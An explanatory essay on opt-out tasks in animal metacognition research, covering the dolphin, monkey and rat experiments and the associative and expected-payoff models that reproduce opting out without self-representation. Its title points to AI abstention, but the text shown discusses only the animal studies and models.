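# Reward-learning models of animal opt-out behavior and what they imply for abstention in AI

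## The opt-out task and what any explanation must reproduce

An opt-out task is a test of perception or memory in which the subject may decline a trial instead of answering it. Comparative psychologists have used such tasks since 1995 to test whether animals can tell when they are likely to be wrong. They mix easy and hard trials, and offer an opt-out response alongside the responses that answer the question (the primary responses). The opt-out response is also called the uncertainty response, the uncertain response or escape in the animal literature. Monkeys, a dolphin and some other animals use it mainly on the hardest trials, and people do much the same in similar tasks.

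A person who skips an exam question because she is unsure of the answer shows metacognition, the monitoring or control of one's own cognitive processes. Many researchers interpret animals' choices to opt out of hard trials the same way. Others have built formal models in which a simulated animal has noisy senses and a memory of past rewards, but no representation of its own state of mind, and still opts out of hard trials. The dispute now extends to AI, because developers also train AI systems by reward and some of those systems decline questions. How well any explanation works depends on exactly what the animals did and what they earned for it, which vary across experiments more than the shared label "opt-out" suggests.

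### A dolphin, some monkeys and a way out

The first experiment, published in 1995 by the psychologist J. David Smith and his colleagues, had one subject, a bottlenosed dolphin named Natua. *The Cognitive Architecture of Uncertainty* (Smith, Jackson and Church, 2019) describes the procedure again. On half the trials Natua heard a tone of exactly 2,100 Hz, and the High response was correct. On the other half the tone was between 1,200 and 2,099 Hz, and Low was correct. A correct response earned food, and a wrong one led to a time-out with no new trials and so no chance to earn food. The opt-out response earned no food itself, but it cancelled the tone and started a new trial that the experimenters had chosen to be easy.

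The dolphin Natua called clearly low tones Low and the 2,100 Hz tone High. The two response curves crossed at about 2,080 Hz, where he gave the two answers equally often, and his opt-outs clustered there. Smith, Beran and colleagues (2009), in *Animal Metacognition*, put the opt-out peak 14 Hz below the High tone, while the 2019 paper puts it near 2,085 Hz. Both figures are about an eighth of a semitone below the High tone (a semitone is the step between neighboring piano keys). Smith's team also tested people, who, like Natua, opted out sparingly and on the trials nearest their threshold.

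He also hesitated on hard trials, where he slowed, wavered and waggled his head. On easy trials he swam at the paddles so fast that his bow wave sometimes soaked the electronics. Observers who did not know the pitch of each tone rated these behaviors. A factor analysis, which looks for a common dimension behind many ratings, found one strong factor of hesitation, and its scores rose and fell with pitch as the opt-outs did. Smith, Jackson and Church take this as evidence against treating the opt-out as an ordinary third answer to a third class of tones, since an animal with a settled habit for each class would have no reason to waver. That seems fair as far as it goes, but an animal pulled equally hard by two habits might waver too. Any explanation must therefore account for the hesitation, which does not by itself show which explanation is right.

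In *The uncertain response in humans and animals* (1997), Smith, Shields and colleagues moved the task to a screen. Rhesus macaques saw a box of lit pixels and judged it sparse or dense, with the boundary between the two in the middle of the range. After an error, the monkey got no food and had a time-out, while opting out led to an easier trial. The monkeys did well on the sparsest and densest boxes, but often made errors near the boundary, where they also opted out most.

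### Percepts and perceptual noise

An animal can respond only to its percept, the impression a stimulus makes on it on a given trial, and not directly to the number of pixels in a box or the frequency of a tone. The same stimulus produces a slightly different percept each time, and this variation is called perceptual noise. Percepts are usually described by a bell curve centered on the true value, with a standard deviation that measures how far they typically fall from it.

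In the sparse-dense task, perceptual noise with a standard deviation of about seven steps, on a density scale where each step adds 1.8%, comes close to reproducing the monkeys' performance. A box could therefore easily look 13% denser or sparser than it was. If an observer with that much noise calls every box that looks denser than the boundary "dense", it will misjudge a box three steps on the dense side about one time in three. At fifteen steps, the error rate drops below one in fifty.

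Reading Natua's curves requires separating the stimulus from the percept. A tone of 2,099 Hz is Low by the rule, but he could hardly have told it from 2,100 Hz. Smith and colleagues report in their 2009 review that he gave more High than Low responses to the hardest Low tones, so he was usually wrong when he answered them. Half of all trials are exactly 2,100 Hz, so a tone that sounds like 2,098 Hz is probably a High tone. The doubtful percepts lie a little lower, and his opt-outs peaked there rather than just below 2,100 Hz, where his error rate was highest. An explanation therefore has to tie opting out to the percept, because the animal has no access to the experimenter's scoring.

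Memory tasks work the same way, with memory strength in place of apparent pitch or density. *Why Cognitive Psychologists Should Know Comparative Psychology* (Smith, 2003) describes monkeys that saw a list of four pictures, one after another, and then had to judge whether a fifth had been among them. They opted out most on pictures from the list positions they remembered worst. On Smith's account, a picture revives a memory trace that is strong, weak or in between, and the in-between traces lead to opting out.

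### Trials the animal cannot refuse

In these experiments the animal could opt out when it made its judgment. Two later designs sometimes removed that option. Allison Foote and Jonathon Crystal (2007) had rats classify a burst of noise lasting from 2 to 8 seconds as short or long, with the dividing line near 4 seconds. Noises of 3.62 and 4.42 seconds were the hardest to classify. After the noise, a rat could usually choose between two holes to poke its nose into. One hole brought out two levers, one for short and one for long, and the other skipped the test. On about a third of the trials, only the hole leading to the test was available. A correct lever press earned six food pellets, an incorrect one earned none, and declining the test earned a guaranteed three (Crystal, 2019).

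He reports that the rats declined more often as the durations got harder to classify. He also reports that their accuracy fell with difficulty, and fell further on the trials they had to take than on those they chose to take. The University of Georgia, in its press release *Something to think about*, announced the first demonstration that any non-primate knows when it doesn't know something, overlooking the earlier work with Natua, a dolphin.

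Hampton (2001), in *Rhesus monkeys know when they remember*, had already used forced trials to study memory. His monkeys saw a sample picture and, after a delay, were tested on picking it out. On two-thirds of the trials, the monkey could choose whether to take the test before it appeared; on the rest, it had to take it. A correct choice earned a prized peanut, and declining earned an ordinary food pellet. The monkeys tended to decline when their memory was poor, and they did well on the tests they accepted.

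Hampton's best control was a trial with no sample, which left the monkeys nothing to remember. They declined the test far more often than after a normal trial with an equally long delay, so the length of the delay could not have been the cue. A particular picture could not have been the cue either, because the same pictures recurred as both samples and wrong answers. The monkeys also accepted some tests after long delays and did well on them. This leaves the presence or absence of the memory itself as what governed the choice. These results do not show whether the monkey represents that memory as its own or simply acts on its strength.

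These studies offer the opt-out at different times, and a good explanation should account for both timings. Natua decided about a tone he had just heard, with all three responses available, while Hampton's monkeys decided before they saw the test. *Metacognition in nonhuman primates*, a 2024 review, notes that most studies offer the opt-out at the same time as the task, and finds strong evidence that rhesus monkeys can monitor some of their memories. *Prospective and concurrent metamemory of familiarity and working memory by rhesus monkeys* (2025) compared the two timings in six male monkeys. Their choices tracked their memory at both times, and did so best when they judged a picture's familiarity at the time of the test.

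### The two criteria

Researchers drew two criteria for metacognition from designs like these. An animal should opt out more often on harder trials, and it should be more accurate on chosen trials, where it could have opted out but answered, than on forced trials, where it had to answer. This difference in accuracy is called the chosen-forced advantage.

Accuracy on chosen and forced trials has to be compared at the same difficulty. An animal that refused every hard stimulus would be more accurate on its chosen trials overall, because only easy ones would be left. If the animal instead opted out at random on a fixed share of trials with the same stimulus, say a noise of 3.62 seconds, its accuracy on that stimulus would be the same whether the trial was chosen or forced. Higher accuracy on the chosen trials means that something the experimenter cannot see varies from one presentation to the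 next and affects both the choice to opt out and the chance of being right.

That hidden information might be a feeling of doubt, or it might be the percept itself. A 3.62-second noise can seem quite short on some trials and middling on others, and a rat that declines the middling ones will do better on the rest. The chosen-forced advantage is therefore good evidence that the animal uses internal information, but it doesn't establish whether that information is about the animal itself.

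### Kinds of explanation

A percept of density is a first-order state, meaning a state about the world. A metarepresentation is a representation of another representation or mental state, such as "I am unsure whether that box was dense". In human adults, the two can occur together so regularly that they are hard to separate, but an animal could in principle have the percept without the thought about it.

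Researchers disagree on whether metacognition requires metarepresentation. In 2003, Smith allowed that one could decide either way whether the monkeys in his memory task showed metacognition. Some readers would count their behavior as metacognition, while others would also require self-reflection or conscious awareness, which his experiment could not show. The dispute over animals is therefore partly about how to define metacognition, but the rival accounts also differ about what goes on in the animal.

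Associative learning builds links between stimuli, responses and outcomes through experience. Near 2,085 Hz, Natua's two primary responses, High and Low, often ended in a time-out, while opting out never did and led to an easy trial. On an associative account, the links from percepts in that region to High and Low therefore stayed weak, and after enough trials those percepts favored opting out over either answer. Response strength is a measure of how strongly a percept favors a response, and the animal tends to make the response with the greatest strength.

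Reinforcement learning, as computer scientists and many neuroscientists use the term, means learning from rewards which actions to take. The learner keeps an estimate of each action's value in each situation. After acting, it computes a prediction error, which is the reward received minus the reward expected, and shifts the estimate slightly in that direction. It can learn that opting out earns more reward than answering for certain percepts, without needing to represent that it is unsure.

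Some designs are more open to such accounts than others. In the 2009 review, Smith and his colleagues admit that their own dolphin study has this problem, because the same threshold tones kept leading to errors and the dolphin, Natua, learned the outcome of every trial. They see another weakness in the studies by Foote and Crystal and by Hampton, where opting out earned food directly. An animal might come to like a response that always earns food, whether or not it has any doubts.

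### What a reward maximizer does

Leave aside for a moment how an animal learns, and ask what it should do if it wants as much reward as possible. Let a correct answer bring a reward r, let an error cost c, and let opting out bring u. Write p for the chance that the answer would be correct, given the percept on this trial. Answering then yields on average

p × r − (1 − p) × c

and opting out yields u. Answering is the better choice when the average exceeds u, which rearranges to

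p > (u + c) / (r + c).

The right-hand side is a threshold that depends only on the payoffs. With r = 1, c = 3 and u = 0, it is 0.75. At an 80% chance of being right, answering is worth 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 on average, so the subject should answer. At 70%, answering is worth 0.7 − 0.9 = −0.2, so opting out is better, even though the subject is more likely to be right than wrong.

For the observer from the sparse-dense scale, percepts scatter with a standard deviation of seven steps. If all densities are equally common, a percept has to lie about 4.7 steps from the boundary for the better answer to have a 75% chance of being correct, so the maximizer opts out whenever a box looks closer to the boundary than that. It opts out on 46% of trials for a box three steps from the boundary and on 7% for a box fifteen steps away, which meets the difficulty criterion. For the three-step box, its accuracy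 would be 67% if it had to answer every time and is 75% on the trials it chooses to answer, which is a chosen-forced advantage. An observer that only compares apparent density with two cutoffs therefore meets both criteria.

It is then less surprising that modelers found the same thing in the animal experiments. In *Metacognition in animals*, Jozefowiez, Staddon and Cerutti (2009) hold that the two criteria can be met in most of these tasks, and they recommend testing models of the behavior rather than designing ever more complex experiments. Crystal came to agree with much of this. In a paper with the same title, Crystal and Foote (2009) concluded that the prevailing standards for showing metacognition were inadequate, and in her dissertation, *Play It Again*, Foote (2010) set out to find a better test.

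In the dolphin and sparse-dense tasks, the formula's penalty for errors comes from the time-out, since no food was taken away. Suppose, for illustration, that an animal that keeps working earns a pellet every ten seconds on average, and that an error stops the task for thirty seconds. The animal then loses three pellets' worth of earning time, so with r equal to one pellet, c is 3 and the threshold is again 0.75. A longer time-out raises c, and so does a richer task, because the animal misses more food each second.

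Opting out can also have value when it earns no food. After Natua opted out, the next trial was sure to be easy. If an easy trial is worth 0.4 more than an average one, u becomes 0.4 and the threshold rises from 0.75 to 0.85. Experimenters can also adjust u directly. In *Rhesus monkeys metacognitively monitor memories of the order of events* (2018), a monkey that declined a test had to touch a red bar to get its pellet, and the researchers set the number of touches separately for each monkey. How often an animal opts out therefore depends on the consequences of each choice as much as on how uncertain the animal is.

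In Foote and Crystal's experiment, r = 6, c = 0 and u = 3, so the threshold is exactly 0.5. A rat that guesses between the two levers is right half the time. An essay that borrows their paper's title, *Metacognition in the Rat*, cross-posted from the blog Putanumonit, points out that such a rat never gains by declining. Five of the eight rats rarely declined, taking the test about 98% of the time. Foote and Crystal attribute this to a failure to learn what the holes meant. The essay's reading is that these five rats understood the payoffs, and the arithmetic supports it.

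The positive results come from the other three rats. By the essay's rough readings of the published charts, they declined about 15%, 70% and 45% of the hardest trials and about 0%, 40% and 20% of the easiest. A plain maximizer would not do this, but an animal that dislikes gambling might, and so might one that values the time it saves by skipping the levers, because a small advantage can change the choice when the odds are nearly even.

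Their accuracy is harder to explain. On the hardest durations, these rats were right about 75% of the time when they had chosen the test and just under 50% when they had been forced to take it. The essay suggests that they sorted the noises into short, medium and long, and pressed a lever at random when they heard a medium noise and could not decline. But guessing on those trials would not lower accuracy that much. On average, the three rats accepted about 57% of the hardest trials when they had a choice. If they would have accepted the same share of the hardest forced trials and got 75% of those right, those correct answers would make up about 43% of all the hardest forced trials, and guessing on the rest would raise the total to about 64%. For the total to fall below 50%, the rats would have to be right on only about one in six of the trials they would have declined, which is much worse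 than guessing.

The data come from only three rats, and the figures were read off a chart, so chance may account for some of the chosen-forced advantage. Removing the usual choice may also have disturbed the rats, so they did worse on forced trials for reasons unrelated to which trials they would have declined. A smaller advantage than these rats showed should therefore not count against a model.

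## Models with fixed response strengths

An animal that opts out to earn more reward needs a way to tell which percepts are worth answering. The simplest proposal is that each percept gives every response a fixed strength and the animal makes the strongest response. In 2008, Smith and three colleagues simulated such animals to see how much of the opt-out pattern they would show.

Smith's group had run many of the original experiments, so it was testing the case against its own interpretation. The group examined two features, food for opting out and feedback after every trial, that left the experiments open to associative explanations. Researchers commonly thought that a chosen-forced advantage ruled out such explanations, but the group knew of no one who had tested this with a formal model.

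### The patterns to match

The team first simulated an observer that sorts percepts with two cutoffs, much like the reward maximizer described earlier. They set its noise and cutoffs so that it behaved like a typical animal in these experiments, then used its choices as the target for the associative models to match.

Simulation 1, which modeled the rats' task, divided the range from 2 to 8 seconds into 71 levels, each 2% longer than the last. The boundary between short and long was level 36, and the difficult 3.62-second noise was level 31. Perceptual noise had a standard deviation of 18 levels, close to that of Foote and Crystal's rats. The observer answered "short" to percepts at level 23 or below, answered "long" at level 49 or above, and opted out in between. On forced trials, it split the scale at level 36. The simulation ran 10,000 chosen and 10,000 forced trials at every level. This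 gave 213 proportions to match, because each of the 71 levels had an opt-out rate, an accuracy on chosen trials and an accuracy on forced trials.

The target for the monkeys' sparse-dense task (Simulation 2) had 41 density levels, a boundary at level 21 and noise of seven levels. The observer opted out when a percept fell between levels 16 and 26. As in the original experiment, there were no forced trials.

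The team ran each observer twice. By chance alone, the two runs differed by an average of 0.5% for the rats' task and 0.3% for the monkeys', so an associative model could not be expected to match an observer more closely than that.

### A rewarded opt-out

In Simulation 3, opting out earns food, as it did for the rats. On each trial, the model adds Gaussian noise to the stimulus level to produce a percept. The percept determines the strength of each response, and the model selects the strongest one available.

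"Short" is strongest for a percept at level 1, the shortest noise, and "long" is strongest at level 71, the longest. Each weakens with distance from its own end of the scale:

strength = e^(−s × distance)

Here distance is the number of levels from the end, and s controls how steeply the strength falls. The exponential shape comes from the psychologist Roger Shepard, who showed that confusions between two stimuli fall off exponentially with the psychological distance between them. Smith's team measured distance from the ends because the end stimuli usually come first in training and are the easiest to get right. The opt-out response has the same strength for every percept because it earns the same food whatever the animal heard.

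The best match had s = 0.098 and an opt-out strength of 0.110. With these values, a percept at level 11 gives "short" a strength of about 0.38 and "long" almost none, so the simulated rat answers "short". A percept at level 31 gives "short" a strength of only 0.05 and "long" 0.02. Both are below the opt-out strength, so the rat opts out. If it cannot opt out, it answers "short", the stronger of the two responses.

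Each primary response becomes weaker than the opt-out response about 22.5 levels from its end of the scale, so the simulated rat opts out whenever the percept lies between about 23.5 and 48.5. The target observer opted out over almost exactly the same range. Across the 213 proportions, the simulated rat differed from the target by 0.4% on average, slightly less than two runs of the target differed from each other.

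The two fitted numbers are less well determined than their three decimal places suggest. Since the strongest response always wins, only the points where the curves cross affect behavior. Halving s to 0.049 and raising the opt-out strength to about 0.33 would leave the crossing points, and therefore every choice, practically unchanged. The fit therefore measures how attractive the food made opting out only relative to answering.

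The team also tried the model on 49 further targets, which combined seven amounts of noise, from 9 to 27 levels, with seven widths of the opt-out region, from 8 to 44 levels. The average difference was 0.9%, so the model can handle an animal with sharper or duller hearing, and one that opts out more or less often. However, every target had its opt-out region centered on the boundary, where the model's two symmetrical curves put it anyway. The 49 fits were therefore a weak test of whether the model could match a differently shaped pattern.

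### An unrewarded opt-out

In Simulation 4, opting out earns no food, and the strength of answering depends on past errors instead of distance from the ends. The team first ran a simulated monkey through 10,000 trials at each density level with no opt-out available, and stored its error rate for every percept. They then set the strength of the better primary response to

strength = e^(−s × error rate)

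Near the boundary, where errors are common, the strength of answering is low. The opt-out response again has a constant strength, because it always has the same neutral consequence.

The best match had s = 0.104 and an opt-out strength of 0.095, and differed from the target by 0.2% on average. These values make sense if the error rates are percentages. In that case, opting out is the strongest response once the error rate for a percept exceeds about 23%, so the simulated monkey answers only when it has at least about a 77% chance of being right. That is close to the 75% threshold that the earlier formula gives when the loss from an error is three times the gain from a correct answer.

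Both close fits are to simulated targets, so they show that fixed response strengths can produce the opt-out pattern, but not that the pattern arose this way in any animal. When Smith's team tried the error-based model on a real monkey that received delayed feedback, the fit was poor.

No one appears to have published a fit of either model to the choices of Natua, the dolphin. Smith and colleagues report none in their 2019 account of his results, and Jozefowiez and colleagues fitted a different model to data from the rats. Simulation 3 would not fit Natua's choices without changes, because two equally steep curves would cross roughly halfway along his scale, near 1,600 Hz, far below the pitch at which he switched between Low and High. The error-based model is more likely to fit, since his errors were concentrated near the High tone, but it would also have to account for the easy trial he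 got after each opt-out.

### Why forced trials go worse

The simulated rat in Simulation 3 is more accurate on chosen trials than on forced ones, although it has no measure of its own confidence. Smith's team explained why with an example that has 500 trials at each of four levels, two short (20 and 30) and two long (42 and 52). Noise shifts every percept by exactly 10 levels, up or down with equal probability. The observer answers "short" at level 31 or below and "long" at 41 or above, and opts out in between. If it has to answer, it uses 36 as the boundary between short and long.

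| True level | Percept | Chosen trial | Forced trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 (short) | 10 | "short", correct | "short", correct |
| 20 (short) | 30 | "short", correct | "short", correct |
| 30 (short) | 20 | "short", correct | "short", correct |
| 30 (short) | 40 | opts out | "long", wrong |
| 42 (long) | 32 | opts out | "short", wrong |
| 42 (long) | 52 | "long", correct | "long", correct |
| 52 (long) | 42 | "long", correct | "long", correct |
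| 52 (long) | 62 | "long", correct | "long", correct |

Each row covers about 250 trials. When the observer has to answer every time, it gets six of the eight rows right, an accuracy of 75%. When it can opt out, it declines two rows, a quarter of all trials, and gets the rest right. The advantage also appears within a single difficulty level. At level 30, accuracy is 50% on forced trials and 100% on chosen ones.

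The closer a percept is to the boundary, the more likely it is that the stimulus was on the other side. The observer can therefore avoid the trials it is most likely to get wrong by comparing the percept with 31 and 41, without knowing which way the noise went or estimating its own confidence.

The example makes the advantage look larger than it would usually be, because its noise comes in only two sizes and the observer would have got every declined trial wrong. With the bell-curve noise of the rat simulation, the simulated rat also declines trials it would have got right. For the 3.62-second noise stimulus, it opts out of about half the trials where it has a choice. It gets about 67% of the trials it answers right, compared with 61% when it has no choice. It would have got about 55% of the declined trials right.

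The chosen-forced advantage for that noise is therefore about six percentage points. The three real rats had an advantage of more than 25 points on the hardest durations, though chance may account for some of that. The 0.4% match is not evidence about the gap, because the target had the same small advantage.

### Extending the model to memory

Crystal and Foote accept that the 2008 model applies to their own rats, and they argue that it also applies to Hampton's monkeys. They replace the duration scale with the strength of a memory, which fades during the delay before the test. As the memory fades, the tendency to pick the remembered picture weakens but the tendency to decline stays constant, so after a long enough delay, declining becomes the stronger response.

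They explain Hampton's trials without a sample picture in the same way. On those trials, the most recent picture the monkey had seen was from the previous trial, and its trace had been fading for a long time. The trace would probably be too weak to compete with declining, so the monkey should decline, as Hampton's monkeys did. On this account, the monkey needs a memory that varies in strength but no further representation of that memory.

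This is a reasonable reading of the no-sample result, though Crystal and Foote only diagram the competing strengths and do not fit a model to Hampton's data. Hampton's monkeys and the rats also had to choose whether to take the test before the possible answers appeared, whereas in the 2008 model, opting out competes directly with the answers. To fit these experiments, the model would need a strength for accepting the test that reflects the strength of an answer the animal cannot yet give.

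### Food for opting out

Smith's team concluded from Simulation 3 that researchers should stop giving food for opting out. The practice was common. The rats and Hampton's monkeys got food for opting out, Suda-King's orangutans got one grape for opting out and two for a correct answer, and Inman and Shettleworth gave their pigeons a small grain reward instead of a large one. Kornell, Son and Terrace rewarded every opt-out because their monkeys were otherwise reluctant to opt out. In each case, the food could give the opt-out response a flat strength of its own.

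A flat opt-out strength alone would make an animal opt out equally often on easy and hard trials. The animal opts out more on hard trials because the primary responses are strong at the ends of the scale and weak in the middle. Food for opting out therefore explains only part of the behavior, though that part would otherwise look most like an expression of doubt.

Some evidence suggests that the food reward for opting out matters. In unpublished work by Smith and Schull, rats that earned nothing for opting out did not do so on trials near their threshold, unlike the three rewarded rats in Foote and Crystal's experiment. The two experiments came from different laboratories and used different tasks, so the food may not be the only reason for the difference.

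Jozefowiez, Staddon and Cerutti (2009), in *Reinforcement and Metacognition*, reject the concern with an example from a quiz show. The host asks which of two soccer teams won a championship and offers $1,000 for the right answer. A contestant who answers wrongly or says "don't know" gets another question. Someone with no interest in soccer may know that she doesn't know the answer, but she should still guess, because only a guess could win the $1,000. Even a subject with metacognition needs an incentive to opt out. They argue that the dispute is about which information the subject uses to decide.

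They are right that a reward for opting out does not rule out metacognition, but it does make the behavior easier to explain without metacognition, which was Smith's worry. Simulation 4, from Smith's own team, is a more serious problem for his recommendation because an unrewarded opt-out also produces the typical pattern there.

Real monkeys also opt out without direct reward. In an experiment that Beran, Smith and colleagues published in 2006, two rhesus macaques judged whether a display had more or fewer dots than a central number. Opting out brought no food, hint or easy trial, only another randomly chosen trial. The monkeys still opted out most often when the number of dots was close to the central number.

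Crystal and Foote point to two remaining rewards for opting out. The monkeys opted out by moving a joystick downward, which had earned them food in earlier experiments. Opting out also avoided the 20-second time-out that followed an error. Crystal and Foote simulated the task with different flat opt-out strengths and found that food earned per minute peaked at an intermediate strength.

The four-level example shows how such a peak arises. Suppose every trial takes five seconds, a correct answer earns one pellet, and an error adds a 20-second time-out. An observer that never opts out earns 4.5 pellets a minute. With cutoffs at 31 and 41, it avoids every error and earns 9. With cutoffs at 21 and 51, it declines many trials it would have answered correctly, and its earnings fall to 6. If it always opts out, it earns nothing.

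Smith and colleagues replied in 2009 that opting out brings food sooner only if the animal does it selectively, which they argue requires an existing way to monitor difficulty or the risk of error. But a flat opt-out strength produces selective opting out without a separate monitor, as long as the primary responses are weaker in the middle of the scale. The animal would only need to find a good level for the flat strength, and it could use the food it earns per minute to do so.

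Capuchin monkeys provide some evidence that animals don't always do this. In an experiment by Beran's team, six capuchins readily learned a rewarded "middle" response to medium densities but hardly used an unrewarded opt-out response to the same stimuli. The researchers then raised the time-out for errors to 90 seconds, when a correct trial took about three. Five of the six still hardly opted out, although doing so would have saved them a lot of time. An account based on saved time has to explain why it would lead macaques to opt out but not these five capuchins.

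### What the model leaves out

The simulated animals in Simulation 3 never learn, because their response strengths are set before the first trial and do not change. The error-based version starts with a complete table of error rates, which the team built from trials with no opt-out. A real animal would have to learn those error rates while it was already able to opt out, and each time it declined a trial, it would not find out whether its answer would have been right.

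Simulation 3 also simplifies the rats' history of reward. Foote and Crystal's rats could earn food for a correct answer at any of the eight durations, four short and four long. But in the model, "short" gets its strength only from the shortest noise and "long" only from the longest. If each rewarded duration added some strength, the curves would fall less steeply at first and might not be exponential.

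The model's largest gap is that it doesn't explain the level of the opt-out strength. Smith's team chose the level by searching for the value that best matched the target. Food for opting out is a good reason for the strength to be above zero, but the model has no rule for converting three pellets, or a 20-second time-out, into a particular number. It therefore cannot predict how much more often a rat would opt out if the reward went from three pellets to four. Jozefowiez and colleagues similarly object that Smith's team gives no reason for the level of the opt-out strength relative to the other two, and that several of the model's assumptions are specific to opt-out tasks.

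## The expected-payoff model and risk aversion

In their behavioral economic model, Jozefowiez and colleagues value every response by the food it brings, so they don't have to guess at an opt-out strength. In the model, the animal has learned how much food each response tends to earn for each percept, and on every trial it makes the response with the highest expected payoff.

*The Behavioral Economics of Choice and Interval Timing* (Jozefowiez, Staddon and Cerutti, 2009) presents the model as an account of how reward affects animals' judgments of time. The model was not designed for opt-out tasks, but the same three researchers first applied this approach to them in 2007.

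### From a percept to an expected payoff

The model puts percepts on a logarithmic scale. A stimulus of intensity I produces percepts that follow a bell curve with mean ln I and a standard deviation σ that is the same for every stimulus. Pairs of stimuli with the same ratio are then equally easy to tell apart, so 2 seconds is as easy to tell from 4 as 4 is from 8. Jozefowiez and colleagues chose this scale because they were modeling timing, and they expect other kinds of noise to give the same general results in opt-out tasks.

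Suppose response R1 earns an amount of food A after stimulus S1, and R2 earns the same amount after S2. The animal has only its percept x to go on, so the value of R1 depends on how likely S1 is given x. Bayes' theorem gives that probability:

P(S1 | x) = P(S1) × P(x | S1) / P(x)

P(S1) is the share of trials on which the experimenter presents S1, P(x | S1) measures how readily S1 produces the percept x, and P(x) measures how common x is across all trials. The expected payoff of R1 is then

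Q1(x) = P(S1 | x) × A

and the payoff of R2 has the same form.

In one simulation, the two stimuli have intensities of 20 and 60. Suppose both are equally common, σ is 0.38, and a correct response earns six pellets. If the stimulus seems to have an intensity of 32, there is about a 65% chance that it was S1. R1 is then worth 3.9 pellets on average and R2 is worth 2.1, so the animal chooses R1.

The same percept always leads to the same response, so the animal's choices vary only because the same stimulus produces different percepts. To find how often a stimulus leads to R1, the modeler adds up the area under that stimulus's bell curve across the percepts for which R1 has the highest payoff.

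The calculation includes P(S1), so the model's predictions also depend on how common each stimulus is. Half of the dolphin Natua's tones were at exactly 2,100 Hz, which would move the model's doubtful region slightly below that pitch, where it also lies in his data.

### Opting out for half the reward

Jozefowiez and colleagues tested the model on Foote and Crystal's rats because that experiment gave every outcome a clear food value. At first, the simulated rat never declined, because the three pellets for declining were worth no more than a guess that might earn six.

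The authors' solution is risk aversion, a preference for a certain reward over a gamble with the same average. Many animals, for example, prefer a certain two units of food to an even chance of one or three. The usual explanation is that each extra unit of food adds less value than the one before. The model represents this by replacing A with a subjective reward

A^c

where c measures the animal's attitude to risk. An animal with c = 1 is risk-neutral, and one with c below 1 is risk-averse. Above 1, it prefers the gamble.

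If p is the chance that the better answer is correct, the simulated rat answers when p × 6^c is greater than 3^c, which rearranges to

p > 0.5^c

The model fit the rats best with c = 0.46, which gives a threshold of about 0.73. Three pellets are worth 73% as much to the rat as six, so it declines whenever its chance of being correct is below 73%. At a 65% chance, a risk-neutral rat would answer, but this one would decline.

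Jozefowiez and colleagues point out that even a rat that knew it had no idea of the answer would be indifferent between declining and guessing unless it was risk-averse. Evidence that the rats were risk-averse would therefore not count against metacognition.

### The fit to the rats

The paper first fits σ to the rats' accuracy on forced trials, where c makes no difference. This gives σ = 0.38, enough noise that a 4-second burst would seem shorter than 2.7 seconds or longer than 5.8 on about a third of trials. The paper then fits c to how often the rats declined. It does not adjust either number to fit accuracy on chosen trials, so the model's figures for those trials are predictions.

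If the eight durations were equally common, the model's equations give approximately these results:

| Duration | Tests declined | Correct on chosen trials | Correct on forced trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.62 or 4.42 s | 47% | 66% | 60% |
| 2.97 or 5.38 s | 37% | 88% | 78% |
| 2.44 or 6.56 s | 23% | 97% | 90% |
| 2 or 8 s | 11% | 99% | 97% |

The simulated rat therefore meets both criteria for metacognition.

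Jozefowiez and colleagues report that the model predicts too few declined tests at the shortest and longest durations. By the rough chart readings mentioned earlier, the three rats declined about 20% of the easiest tests on average, compared with the model's 11% in the table. They also report that the model predicts higher accuracy on chosen trials at every duration, whereas the rats showed this advantage only at the hardest durations.

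The model also fails to match the size of the accuracy gap. The rats' advantage on the hardest durations was more than 25 percentage points, compared with about six in the model. The model's largest gap is at the next-hardest durations. Other parameter values produced an advantage only on the hardest trials, but they did not give the best fit.

They correctly consider the misses irrelevant to their main point, that a model without metacognition can meet both criteria. But the misses matter for whether these rats chose the way the model describes, and the evidence on that is mixed.

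The fixed-strength model from Smith's team does no better on accuracy, because it produces almost the same choices. Its noise for the rats' task is 0.36 on the logarithmic scale, close to the 0.38 here. In both models, the simulated rat declines when a sound seems to last between about 3.1 and 5.1 seconds.

The expected-payoff model predicts how often rats will decline a test as the reward for declining changes. For the hardest tests, it predicts that they will decline 47% of the time with three pellets, about 69% with four, and about 21% with two. With one pellet, they should never decline, because even a guess is worth more to them. The fixed-strength model can't make these predictions without a new fit, so varying the reward would be a good test of the expected-payoff model's extra assumptions.

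### Is it really risk aversion?

The value of c came from the same choices that it helps to explain, so anything else that made declining attractive, such as the time saved by skipping the levers, would also have lowered it. Researchers could check the value by offering the same rats a gamble with no noises to judge. If c is 0.46, a rat should prefer three certain pellets to a chance at six until that chance reaches about 73%.

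A single value of c also hides large differences among the rats. If all three had the same perceptual noise, c would have to be roughly 0.8 for the rat that declined about 15% of the hardest tests and roughly 0.26 for the one that declined about 70%. For the five rats that almost always took the test, c would have to be close to 1 or higher. Rats may well vary this much in their attitude to risk, but the opt-out data alone cannot show it.

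*The Curious Incident of the Capuchins* (Smith, Beran and colleagues, 2009) argues that no behavioral economic model can explain why the capuchins readily made a rewarded "middle" response but hardly used an unrewarded opt-out. It accepts that a model might fit both tasks with different parameter values, but objects that this would not explain why the animals' parameters changed.

The published model can explain the capuchins' behavior. It counts only food, so an opt-out that earns none has a payoff of zero and the animal should never use it, while a rewarded middle response is worth making. The model cannot explain why two macaques opted out of Beran's dot-counting task when doing so earned no food. It would explain this if it also counted the time saved by avoiding time-outs, but it would then have to assume that capuchins care less about lost time. The paper gives no independent evidence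 for that assumption.

### Extending the model to memory

To cover memory tasks such as Hampton's, Jozefowiez and colleagues use an idea from the psychologists White and Wixted, who treated forgetting as a problem of telling stimuli apart. The remembered value of a picture follows a bell curve that widens during the delay:

σ = d0 + k × D

Here d0 is the noise with no delay, D is the length of the delay, and k is how quickly the noise grows.

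A simulation used a simple version of the task with two samples, in which opting out earned half as much as a correct answer. The simulated animal learned the task with no delay and was then tested at longer delays. Its opt-outs rose with the delay at first but then fell, whereas the monkeys opted out more as the delay grew.

A small example shows why. The two samples are at −1 and +1 on the memory scale, the noise is 0.5 when there is no delay, and c stays at 0.46. The animal learns to opt out when the remembered value lies between about −0.12 and +0.12. The middle column below gives its opt-out rate if it keeps those cutoffs as the noise grows, and the last column gives the rate if it learns separate cutoffs for each delay.

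| Noise at the test | Same cutoffs at every delay | Separate cutoffs for each delay |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3% | 3% |
| 1 | 6% | 24% |
| 2 | 4% | 61% |
| 4 | 2% | 94% |

As the bell curve widens, more of it at first falls between the fixed cutoffs. It then becomes so wide that most of it lies outside them, often on the wrong side. After a long delay, the animal treats a misleading memory as a good one because it ignores how long ago it saw the sample.

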